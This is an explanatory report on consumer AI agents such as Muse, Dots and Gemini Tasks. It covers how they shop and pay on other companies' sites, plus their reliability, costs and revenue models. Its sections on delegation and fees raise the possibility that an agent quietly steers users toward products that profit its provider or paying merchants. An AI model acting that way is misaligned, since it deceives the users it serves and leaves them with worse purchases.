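# AI agents that act for users across online platforms: commercial motives, oversight and competition

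## What is an AI agent that acts for a user online?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal its user has set. Since 2025, the large AI developers have offered consumers agents that do this on the open internet. These agents open websites, sign in to their users' accounts, read and write messages, book appointments and pay for goods, mostly on services that belong to companies other than the agent's developer. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in September 2026, introduced the idea to a wide audience.

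### Chatbot, script and agent

Someone whose kettle breaks can ask a chatbot for help choosing a new one. The chatbot may search the web, then reply with text on what to look for and perhaps three models with prices. The person still has to open a shop's website, sign in, check that the kettle is in stock, pay, and follow up if the parcel doesn't arrive.

A fixed script is a program that follows rules somebody wrote beforehand. A simple one might reorder the same kettle from the same shop whenever its owner presses a button. It is fast and does the same thing every time. But if the shop drops that model or redesigns its checkout page, the script has no rule to follow, so it stops or orders the wrong thing.

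An agent starts from a goal and some limits, and works out the steps as it goes rather than following a sequence written in advance. For example, a user might ask it to replace a kettle by Friday for at most £40. The agent could find the old order in the user's mailbox, see that the warranty has two months left, and ask whether the user would rather claim on that. If not, it compares offers, rules out any that would arrive after Friday, adds a kettle to the basket and waits for the user to agree before buying. If that kettle sells out in the meantime, it moves to the next best.

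Real purchases already look much like this. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) recounts one by Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app. Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked Woodward about wattage and colour, checked out through Google Pay and found a discount code worth $10. Because companies choose their own demonstrations, this example shows that such a purchase can work but not how often it does. The same app is also a chatbot, and a switch on its home screen moves it from Chat to Task.

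The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, makes the same two distinctions in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). Traditional automation follows predefined rules and chatbots mainly produce answers, whereas an agent takes in its surroundings, decides what to do next and does it. Many chatbots search the web, so looking things up is not enough to make a system an agent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the CMA coordinates with the UK's regulators for finance, data protection and communications, offers a test for doubtful cases in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). Under this test, an agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting, and so completes a task of several steps with limited supervision. The DRCF's definition is broad enough to include recommendation algorithms that involve no language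 model. The consumer products do run on language models, so a user can state the goal in an ordinary sentence.

### The four parties

Four parties take part when an agent buys something. The user sets the goal. The agent provider, such as Meta or OpenAI, offers the agent. The platform is the online service where the agent acts, such as a shop, mailbox or booking site. The merchant is the business that sells to the user. If Muse buys the kettle from a small trader on eBay, Meta is the agent provider, eBay is the platform and the trader is the merchant.

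The roles can overlap. A kettle maker with its own web shop is both platform and merchant. Google provides an agent and runs the email, map and payment services that the agent uses. Some tasks involve fewer parties. For example, an agent that sorts a user's email deals with a platform but no merchant.

The arrangement is unusual because the user has accounts with both the platform and the agent provider, but those two companies may have no agreement with each other. The agent often uses the platform under the user's own login. Merchants may also have no agreement with the provider. In another of Woodward's errands, Gemini telephoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment for the family's Honda, and the dealership did not have to sign up first. According to Newsroom America, Gemini immediately tells the person who answers that it is an AI, and businesses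 can opt out of the calls.

Businesses also run agents that work for them. The CMA found in March 2026 that most deployment was of this kind, with agents handling service requests or processing refunds within tight limits. A user's agent that asks for a refund may well be dealing with a business's agent.

### Delegation, and the trouble with representatives

A user delegates to an agent by authorizing it to act within stated limits. These limits can cover what the agent may see and do, how much it may spend and how long it may act. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Muse's permissions separate reading from writing and can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. Gemini lets users set a hard spending cap. Users can also limit an agent through approval steps, where it must stop until the user agrees. According to Keverenge (2026),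 in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Dots can fill in a user's saved passwords with permission, but the user still approves every purchase.

Even carefully drawn limits leave the agent some choices. The CMA describes the change as a move "from using tools to delegating outcomes", and an outcome can be reached in many ways. A user who asks for "a kettle under £40 by Friday" has not said whether a £25 model would do as well, which of six sellers to use, or whether to add an extended warranty. The agent is convenient because it makes these choices for the user.

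Acting on someone else's behalf creates a problem much older than software. An estate agent knows the local market far better than the person selling the house, and on a percentage commission gains little by holding out for a slightly higher price, so a quick sale may suit the estate agent better than the client. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, where the principal is the person being represented. It arises when the representative knows something the principal cannot easily check and somebody on the representative's side gains from a choice that isn't the best one for the principal. Both conditions are necessary, because a representative with the same interests would use that knowledge to help the principal, and a principal who could see everything would reject a choice that didn't suit them.

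There is a knowledge gap between an AI agent and its user, because the agent may have gone through sixty listings while the user sees only one kettle and a button. The differing interest belongs to the company that trains and configures the agent, or to a merchant that pays for its place in the results, since the software itself earns nothing from the sale. If the provider takes a fee from the shop, the user cannot tell from the approval screen whether the fee affected the choice. The user can reject a kettle that is too expensive or the wrong colour, but cannot tell from the approval step whether a better one was left out.

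The first risk the CMA lists is that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It warns that people could end up with products that are less suited to them and more profitable for others. The DRCF adds that undisclosed partnerships or business models could shape an agent's aims. Both present this as a possibility, and both rightly treat error as a separate problem, since even a faithful agent can misread a page or invent a fact. Better models should reduce such errors, but they don't make an agent loyal, and an agent that serves the wrong interest will do so more effectively as it becomes more capable.

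### Five levels of autonomy

How much this matters depends on how much the agent does on its own. The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels. The descriptions below follow the DRCF, and the online examples illustrate them.

| Level | What the service does | Online example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does only what the user asks in the moment, with no memory, initiative or outside action | Summarises a shop's returns policy |
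| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search or a calendar, and leaves execution to the user | Finds three kettles that can arrive on a day when the user is home; the user orders one |
| Operator | Handles a bounded job from start to finish once authorised, copes with routine exceptions and reports back | Rings round for a car service, books the slot and enters it in the calendar |
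| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions | Notices that a television bought last month is now cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and asks whether to claim |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and a kill switch | Runs a household's shopping and bills for a year, changing suppliers as it goes |

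In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and described the top two levels as still largely theoretical. Operator-level agents are now common. For example, Google has a test version of Gemini that uses food and ride apps inside a virtual phone, with the user confirming the order. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people*, reports its extension to the UK, India and Japan in November.

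The DRCF's description of the collaborator level has become outdated faster. The television example comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, which describes a Dot that spots a $300 price drop and starts the refund request once the user approves. This is OpenAI's account of its own product and does not show how reliably a Dot can do this. Still, a service that fits the DRCF's fourth level is on sale for $20 a month, about eight months after the DRCF called that level mostly theoretical. The fifth level remains hypothetical for consumers, and Muse also stops for approval before more sensitive actions.

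Each level on the scale describes an arrangement between a person and a service rather than a fixed property of the software. A Dot works as a tool when it summarises one email, but not when it has a standing instruction to watch the household's bills. The user can switch it from one arrangement to the other with a single sentence.

### From Operator to Dots

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator used web pages by clicking and typing in a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers. Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, followed on 9 July 2025 with Comet, a web browser with an agent built in. Eight days later OpenAI launched Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* lists jobs OpenAI had in mind for it, such as planning a Japanese breakfast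 for four and buying the ingredients. ChatGPT agent asked permission before "actions of consequence". Most paying customers got 40 messages a month.

These agents handled single errands that the user started and could interrupt. The next products were designed for longer work, at first in the office. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026, and OpenAI responded in July with ChatGPT Work, according to The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies*. The models had also become better at multi-step tasks. The DRCF cites GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of questions that are simple for people but hard for software. People scored 92%, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. By March 2026 several leading systems scored in the mid-to-high 80s, though the DRCF warns that developers can improve their scores by practising on the test.

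Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. Both keep working in the cloud after the user has closed the app. Fried (2026) observed in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that Meta went straight for the mass market while OpenAI started with high-end subscribers. Private customers at first needed a plan costing at least $100 a month to use a Dot. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan worldwide.

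Google has been the quickest to lower the price of its agent. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that Tasks in Gemini was now free in six countries. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists them as the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India; five weeks earlier, Google had named only paying subscribers as eligible. The agent can phone businesses only in the US, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google concedes that it still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

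Anthropic has been more hesitant with private customers. Its Claude Duet, announced on 21 October as a research preview, checks a subscriber's email, calendar and other accounts every few hours, drafts replies and follows up on unfinished business such as unpaid invoices. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*, notes that the company built it for professionals and small-business owners and has not said what it will cost after the preview. At launch, US subscribers could join a waiting list. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has Grok Bots. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, groups them with Muse and Dots as agents that retain context and keep working over time.

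Apple is notably absent from the companies offering agents. In late September Fried judged that its AI was not really at the agent stage, though the revamped Siri has the advantage of being on every iPhone. Amazon, already one of the largest shopping platforms, also became an agent provider in April 2025, when it began testing Buy for Me, a feature of its shopping app that orders goods from other brands' own websites.

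## How does an agent complete a task on another company's website?

An agent works through a website in a loop. It observes the page, decides on one action, carries it out and observes the result. A purchase can take twenty or more rounds, many of them for routine steps such as closing a cookie banner or choosing a delivery slot.

The AI model in an agent takes in text and images but produces only text, so ordinary software operates the website for it. The software captures the page, either as a screenshot or as the code behind it, and sends it to the model with the user's goal and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an instruction, such as to click "Add to basket" or type a postcode into a certain box. The software follows the instruction, waits for the page to change and captures it again. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished, a step needs approval or there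 is nothing left to try.

An agent can carry on where a fixed script would break, because the model gets a new view of the page in every round. If a shop has moved its checkout button, the next screenshot shows where it is now. But the model also has to make a new decision each round, and it can get any of them wrong.

### Inside Comet

A lawsuit over Amazon's effort to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its shop produced an unusually detailed public description of one such loop. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's Comet browser, and the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had to determine which computers were exchanging data. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's bulletin published by WSGR Data Advisor, quotes the description in the court's ruling of 4 August. When a user asks for an item on Amazon,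 the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

The court drew on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which divides Comet into three parts. The browser runs on the user's computer and is the only part that contacts Amazon. The Assistant runs inside the browser, where it reads and operates the page. Perplexity's AI systems run on the company's own servers and determine what the Assistant should do next. EFF, a digital-rights group, and four other organisations filed the brief in support of Perplexity, but the court said its explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

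In one round of shopping for a kettle, the browser requests a page of search results from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends Perplexity a picture of the page with the user's request. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction to open the third result, the Assistant clicks on it, and the browser requests that kettle's page from Amazon. The court said the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*). It needs direction from the user and instructions from the servers.

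EFF's brief says that the user's password stays on the user's device. After the login, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, which is a string of characters. The browser presents it on later visits, as Chrome and Firefox do, so that Amazon recognises the customer. The brief says that no part of Comet accesses private data such as past purchases unless the user or the Assistant opens a page that displays them. Comet can then send the page's contents to Perplexity with the next request, because a screenshot can contain whatever the page shows.

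### Whose computer does the work

Comet's agent depends on the user's computer, so a task that needs the browser stops when the computer shuts down. Muse and Dots avoid this by running in the cloud.

Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated by software in a data centre. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the machine has its own browser and stores the user's data and login details for connected services. Axios reports that users can watch the browser. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, even those the user has typed into the browser. A separate program called Sentinel checks everything Muse sends to the internet. Meta has also announced a later version, Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". That wording suggests Meta could technically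 access the ordinary version.

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot also has its own cloud computer and browser. Its user can follow the work in an Activity View and redirect it. Users always have to do some tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

These set-ups look alike to the customer but not to the shop. Comet's requests come from the customer's own computer, while requests from Muse or a Dot come from a data centre, where many unwanted bots also run. The difference could also matter in court. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and WSGR Data Advisor advises companies building agents to avoid such direct connections.

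### Three routes to a service

An agent can use a website the way a person would. This is the most general method, because almost every online business already has a website and doesn't need to build anything new or agree to anything. It is also the clumsiest, because the agent has to interpret a layout designed for people, with pop-ups, adverts and greyed-out buttons.

An agent can instead call a programming interface, which a service builds for other software to use. If an agent requests Friday's appointments from a calendar's interface, it gets back a list with times and places, so it doesn't have to find them in an image of the calendar. A connector packages such an interface so that a user can link it to an agent in a few clicks. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. Connectors are quicker and leave less room for misreading, but the service decides what its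 connector can do. For example, Shopify's *Checkout MCP* describes a connector to the many shops that run on Shopify's software. An agent can use it to fill a basket and prepare the checkout, and the connector then sends the buyer to the shop's own site to finish.

Ordinary connectors use different messages for each service. A commerce protocol defines a few shared messages for shopping, so any agent that follows the protocol can place an order with any merchant that follows it. Shopify's connector combines the two approaches because its messages follow Google's protocol.

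### Google's protocol, message by message

Before an order under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the agent and the merchant each publish a profile of the versions and features they support. The agent includes a link to its profile in its requests, and the merchant chooses from what both support, according to the official specification, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). A small shop can therefore take an order even if it doesn't support an optional feature.

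The checkout has five operations: create, get, update, complete and cancel. Google's guide for merchants, *Native checkout REST API implementation*, walks through an order for running shoes at $100 and a T-shirt at $25.

1. The user clicks "Buy now". Google sends the merchant a create message with the product numbers, the quantities and the delivery town, state and ZIP code, but no name or street. The merchant opens a checkout session and returns the price: $125 for the goods, $5.49 in fees, $5 for shipping and an estimated $10.50 in tax, which makes $145.99. It also lists the payment methods it accepts and marks the order "incomplete", because it doesn't yet know who is buying.
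2. The user changes the delivery address from Sunnyvale to nearby Mountain View. Google sends an update message, and the merchant recalculates. Shipping is now $6 and tax $11.20, so the total rises to $147.69.
3. The user clicks "Pay with GPay". Google sends another update, this time with the buyer's name, email address, phone number and full delivery address. The merchant checks the total again and marks the order "ready_for_complete".
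4. Google sends the complete message. It contains a payment token, which is a code that stands in for the card, and some information for the merchant's own fraud checks, such as the buyer's IP address. The merchant takes the payment and returns an order number with a link to the order's page.

The get message retrieves the current state of the session, and the cancel message closes it. If everything is out of stock, the merchant refuses to open a session and returns an error with a link to its own site. If the merchant still needs a delivery window when the complete message arrives, it can ask for one instead of confirming the order.

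The merchant calculates every total, so the agent can't misread a price on a cluttered page or overlook a fee. The merchant receives the buyer's name only when the buyer is about to pay. The protocol doesn't cover the choice of shoes, which happens before the create message. It also doesn't make the purchase autonomous, since in Google's guide a person clicks to start the checkout and the payment.

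### Rival protocols and the card networks

The main rival is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the payments company created ACP with OpenAI and Meta. An engineer who knew the other protocol would find most of ACP familiar. The merchant again builds a checkout that agents can create, update and complete by message. Other parts of ACP cover browsing a catalogue, letting an agent use a buyer's account with a shop, and sending updates on shipping, delivery and refunds.

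ACP handles payment through what OpenAI calls delegated payment. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry date, based on what the user has chosen to buy. The merchant's payment company turns this request into a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant in the message that completes the checkout. The merchant, which remains the seller, then takes the payment as it would for any other order. UCP payments can work similarly. The payment company Adyen's instructions for UCP include a step that exchanges the shopper's payment details for a single-use token.

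The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) appeared in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT, according to First Pier's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)*. OpenAI soon turned away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had a redesigned service for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). But Stripe lists a version of the protocol dated 17 April 2026, so work on the standard continued.

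The card networks standardise only how an agent pays and leave the basket to others. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes Visa's June 2026 plan to issue card tokens that only a specific agent can use, identify the agent and watch for fraud. In principle this works at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa. American Express has a scheme called Agentic Commerce Experiences, and Mastercard is also working with OpenAI. The card networks have a considerable advantage over UCP and ACP because they already connect banks and shops, so they don't have to persuade each shop to build a new checkout.

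### Paying without handing over the card

Anyone who has a card's number, expiry date and security code can try to reuse them elsewhere. An agent that held these details could leak them or spend more than its user intended, so the new payment services give the agent a substitute for them.

Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Stripe says that more than a million businesses accept Link, and Muse can check out at these with a payment method the user has saved. For other businesses, Link creates a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Muse can therefore buy from many more businesses, because those that don't accept Link can treat the virtual card as an ordinary card. In both cases, the user approves the total in the chat, and Muse never sees the underlying payment details.

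OpenAI launched its own version, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was first available for Dots belonging to adult US subscribers to the Pro plan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes the procedure. After registering a card, the user reviews the basket, the price and the card to be used for each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and charges the real card behind it. Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, which should help if a customer later denies having agreed to the purchase, a worry that Fortune (2026) attributes to banks and retailers.

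At launch, users could not set limits in advance and let the Wallet make purchases without them. OpenAI expects them to do so eventually, by fixing a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) describes the Wallet as already paying within limits that the customer sets, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires a security check. This is more cautious than the plan Visa described in June, which included spending caps and approval thresholds. A cap would let an agent buy washing powder without interrupting the user, but it would not stop the agent from buying the wrong kind if the price was within the cap.

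A valid token doesn't guarantee that the payment goes through. Shops have spent years tuning their defences against automated checkouts, such as those ticket touts use. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that a shop's fraud filter may still refuse a purchase the user has approved. OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for bots to sign their requests so that websites can verify where they come from. Until a shop does so, its firewall may block a paying customer's agent by accident.

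### One purchase from request to receipt

Suppose a user asks a Dot to buy a kettle for under $50 and have it delivered by Friday. The Dot shops on ordinary web pages and pays with ChatGPT Wallet. This example is invented, but its steps follow published descriptions of Dots and the Wallet.

| Step | The user sees | The Dot sees | The shop sees | The card network sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Their own message | The message and what it remembers about the user | Nothing | Nothing |
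| Search | The Dot's activity, if they choose to watch | Listings, prices and delivery dates at several shops | Page requests from a cloud computer | Nothing |
| Basket | The Dot's activity, if they choose to watch | Stock, shipping cost and a total of $46.20 | One kettle in a basket, then a name and address | Nothing |
| Approval | The kettle, the total and the selected card | A purchase awaiting approval | An unfinished checkout | Nothing until the user approves |
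| Payment | Confirmation that the payment went through | No real card details | A substitute card number | The shop, the amount, the substitute number and the real card |
| Receipt | An order confirmation and a charge on their usual card | The confirmation page | A paid order to pack and send | A completed payment |

The shop sells directly to the user and keeps control of pricing, delivery and returns. It sees the order but not what the user asked the agent for, so it can't tell that the user would have accepted a cheaper kettle. The shop may not know that an agent is buying unless the agent identifies itself.

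If the kettle sells out in the chosen colour during the approval step, the Dot has to go back to the basket. Its user must then approve the new item, because the first approval covered a different one. With Link, the virtual card would also be tied to the approved purchase. In a UCP checkout, the few messages described above would replace most of the work between the basket and the receipt.

### How small errors add up

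Each extra step is another chance to go wrong. As an illustration, suppose that a task takes 20 steps, that each one succeeds 98% of the time, and that a failure at any step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one tells us nothing about success at another, the chances multiply:

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 (20 times) = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An agent that succeeds at 98% of its steps would finish about 67% of 20-step tasks. To finish 90%, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of its steps. Shortening the task also helps. With the same 98% success rate per step, the agent would finish about 92% of four-step tasks. This is a practical reason to use commerce protocols and connectors, which can reduce the number of steps.

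These figures are not measurements of any product, and real steps are rarely independent. An agent that can't read one shop's unusual menu will probably fail on that menu repeatedly but have no trouble with a simpler site. Failures then cluster in a few tasks, and more of the other tasks succeed. If a task has 20 steps and each step fails 2% of the time on average, the agent could finish anywhere from 60% to 98% of tasks. It would finish 98% if all the failures fell in the same 2% of tasks, and 60% if no task contained more than one failure.

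An agent can also recover from errors, for example by noticing on the next screenshot that it clicked the wrong link and going back. If it repaired half of its errors, the effective reliability of each step would be 99%, and it would finish about 82% of its tasks, assuming the steps are independent. Recovery is harder once the agent has sent an email or bought a nonrefundable ticket, which is a good reason to require approval just before such actions.

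A test by Visa gives a rough idea of how often agents succeed at a whole shopping trip. According to Wahba, Visa had 22 agents make 15 trips each in the autumn of 2026, shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. That is lower than the 67% in the illustration, but the cause was often a single mistake rather than several small ones. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. An agent could then do every remaining step correctly and still buy the wrong television.

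## Why do AI developers want agents working across other companies' services?

AI developers want to sell a service that completes people's errands, and most errands involve a shop, mailbox or booking site that the developer doesn't own. On 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale, and that heavy users could subscribe. Other motives, such as gathering data and making it harder for users to leave, are largely inferred from what the companies stand to gain.

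Developers also say they want to help people. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, pointed out in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* (2025) that the wealthy have always had assistants, while the average US household spends nearly 20 hours a week on housework, logistics and errands. Simo wanted ChatGPT to offer everyone that kind of support. Zuckerberg wants Muse to serve billions of people and described this as both a mission and a strategy, according to an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). These aims may well be sincere, but developers still need money to pay for computing.

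### Why agents cost more to run than chatbots

A chatbot can often answer a question by running its model once, while an agent runs its model in every round of its loop, with a longer record to read each time. Developers measure this work in tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. Screenshots also use tokens.

Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads all of it every time. It reads 2,000 tokens in the first round, 4,000 in the second and 40,000 in the twentieth. The total for a 20-round purchase is:

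2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,000 × 210 = 420,000 tokens

A chatbot that read one such page and replied would read only 2,000 tokens. Long tasks are especially expensive, because a 40-round task would take almost four times as many tokens as a 20-round one. These numbers are invented, and developers can reduce the cost by summarising the record or saving the results of earlier processing. The provider still pays for many runs of the model, and for Muse and Dots it also pays for a cloud computer.

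In July 2026, France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, also concluded in *AI agents* that the cost of running a model grows with use and is significantly higher for agents because they work in successive stages. This is awkward for a company like Meta, which built its business on free services. An additional person scrolling through Instagram costs Meta very little, whereas an agent working through someone's long shopping list uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

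An analyst on the October call asked whether Muse could follow Meta's usual approach of building an audience first and making money later. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would start earning "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", partly because of computing costs, Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI*. He also expects Muse to use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year. If that happens, most of the figures below will be much better for Meta, but this is Meta's own forecast, and the company has a financial stake in it.

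### Subscriptions

The simplest way to cover these costs is to charge the user. Muse has a free tier and two paid ones, which cost $20 and $100 a month according to Axios. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that he expected the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions "help us cover" the cost of computing for the heaviest users.

Meta's free tier allows 100 million tokens a week, according to a launch post by Zuckerberg quoted in eesel AI's *Meta Muse pricing*. If every token the model reads counts towards that limit, it would cover about 238 of the 20-round purchases above each week. Few households buy that much, so most people have little reason to pay, and Meta needs another way to earn money from them.

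OpenAI depends more on subscriptions, since private customers need at least the $20 plan to use a Dot. A subscription brings in the same amount whether or not the user buys anything, so it doesn't reward the provider for pushing sales. However, it does make a customer who rarely uses the agent more profitable than one who uses it all day.

A subscription to an agent is worth more if the agent can use other companies' services. An agent confined to Meta's own apps could find a friend's birthday on Facebook but couldn't order the present from an independent shop. Simo made a similar point about ChatGPT, writing that each new data source a user connects would "create even more actions" for the assistant to take.

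### Transaction fees

Meta intends to make money from free users by charging the businesses they buy from. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that the agent will stay free unless people want more tokens or more advanced models. Transaction fees are the only income Meta has announced that would grow as free users buy more. Meta also sells subscriptions, so Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, overstates the role of these fees by saying Meta is putting all its hopes in them.

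Whether fees can cover the costs depends on how often an attempt ends in a sale. Suppose the fee is 2% and the user buys something for $80. The provider earns $1.60. If each attempt costs $0.40 in computing, four attempts cost $1.60, so the provider breaks even when one attempt in four ends in a sale. More generally:

break-even success rate = cost per attempt ÷ (fee rate × price)

| Price of the purchase | Fee at 2% | Break-even rate at $0.40 per attempt | Break-even rate at $0.04 per attempt |
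|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0.30 | Loses money even if every attempt succeeds | About 13% |
| $80 | $1.60 | 25% | 2.5% |
| $200 | $4.00 | 10% | 1% |

All of these rates and costs are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out refunds and customer support. It also omits the many tasks that never lead to a purchase, such as sorting email, which the fees would have to cover. At $0.40 per attempt, a provider would make good money on flights and televisions but lose money on small purchases such as washing powder. The last column applies a tenfold fall in costs, like the one Zuckerberg predicts, which makes a big difference to those small purchases.

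Zuckerberg says Muse's average purchase is over $200, which would put it near the bottom row. The Chinese translation indicates that this average includes travel, so it is probably a poor guide to everyday shopping. With a percentage fee, the provider also earns more when the user picks a more expensive product, which could create a conflict of interest.

Meta wants to do much more than break even. Osmonbekov reports that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user over time. At a 2% fee, earning $300 a year from one person would take $15,000 of purchases, or 75 purchases of $200 each. Some households might let an agent handle that much, but for most it would be a large part of their spending. To earn what Zuckerberg expects, Meta would probably need a higher fee, many subscribers or some other income.

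Revenue from these fees is still tiny. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, puts the orders that agents placed through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday at $20 million. A 2% fee on all of them would come to $400,000, less than Meta earned from advertising in an average minute of the third quarter.

### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI tried transaction fees a year before Meta. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which at first let users buy from US Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Buyers paid nothing extra, and merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. By March 2026 OpenAI had shifted its focus from Instant Checkout to product search.

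Payments returned to ChatGPT in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which requires much less work from shops than Instant Checkout did. Each merchant had to connect its systems to ChatGPT to use Instant Checkout, but the Wallet's substitute card numbers, like Muse's virtual cards, work on a shop's ordinary checkout page.

This payment method is the most widely accepted but the hardest for agent providers to charge merchants for, because a shop that has signed nothing with OpenAI or Meta can receive an agent's order without owing the provider a fee. That may be one reason Meta wants businesses to run their own agents that deal directly with Muse. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company was developing a standard for such dealings, called the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. Its stated purpose is to let agents interact securely. The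 link to fees is an inference, based on the fact that a business that signs up to deal with Muse will have terms with Meta, which can include a fee.

### Advertising and referral payments

Merchants can also pay for advertising, whether or not the people who see it buy anything, or pay whoever refers a customer to them. Amazon, for example, has long paid websites a commission when a visitor follows their link and buys something. An agent provider could earn the same kind of commission by choosing a product and sending the user to the shop to finish the order.

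An agent would be an attractive place to advertise because its users reveal what they are about to buy. Someone who tells Muse to replace a kettle by Friday is almost certainly going to buy one, while someone who looks at kettles on Instagram may only be curious. In *Meta free-agent economics*, Neely (2026) expects Meta to make money from this through sponsored recommendations, preferred merchants and a percentage of each transaction. Neely, who advises companies on AI, inferred this from how Meta makes money elsewhere. Meta confirmed the transaction fees a few weeks later but has not confirmed the sponsored recommendations. Neely also expected Meta not to charge for Muse, which was wrong because Muse had paid tiers from the start.

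Meta's statements suggest that advertising is not its motive. Muse had no adverts at launch, and Meta says its advertising systems do not receive what people tell Muse or what is stored on their private cloud computers. This promise is significant because Meta got about 98% of its third-quarter revenue from advertising.

Still, The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* rightly calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system", so Meta could change it later. Muse Confidential VM, the planned version that only the user can unlock, would make the promise much harder to break because Meta couldn't read the data.

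The promise also has limits. In October, according to the translation on 东方财富网, Zuckerberg said that users would be able to link Muse to Meta's other apps to better personalise their content and adverts. If linking is a free choice, this doesn't contradict the promise, which is about what Muse shares on its own. But how free the choice is would depend largely on how Meta asks, since people often accept whatever a set-up screen suggests. Many shops also report their sales to Meta to measure whether their adverts worked. Meta's promise covers the user's conversations and cloud computer, but doesn't mention purchases that shops report afterwards.

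In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with US adults on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. It said it would label the adverts, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. The test left out Plus and Pro, the plans that now give private customers a Dot. At that stage, OpenAI was using adverts to help pay for free users' questions and subscriptions to pay for the more expensive work.

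### Data for training and personalisation

By default, Meta can use what people ask its models. Axios reports that users can turn this off, and Meta confirms that they can opt out of having their interactions used to train its AI. The default matters because many people never open the settings. Keeping data out of the advertising systems also doesn't keep it out of training, so a user who cares about both has to opt out of training.

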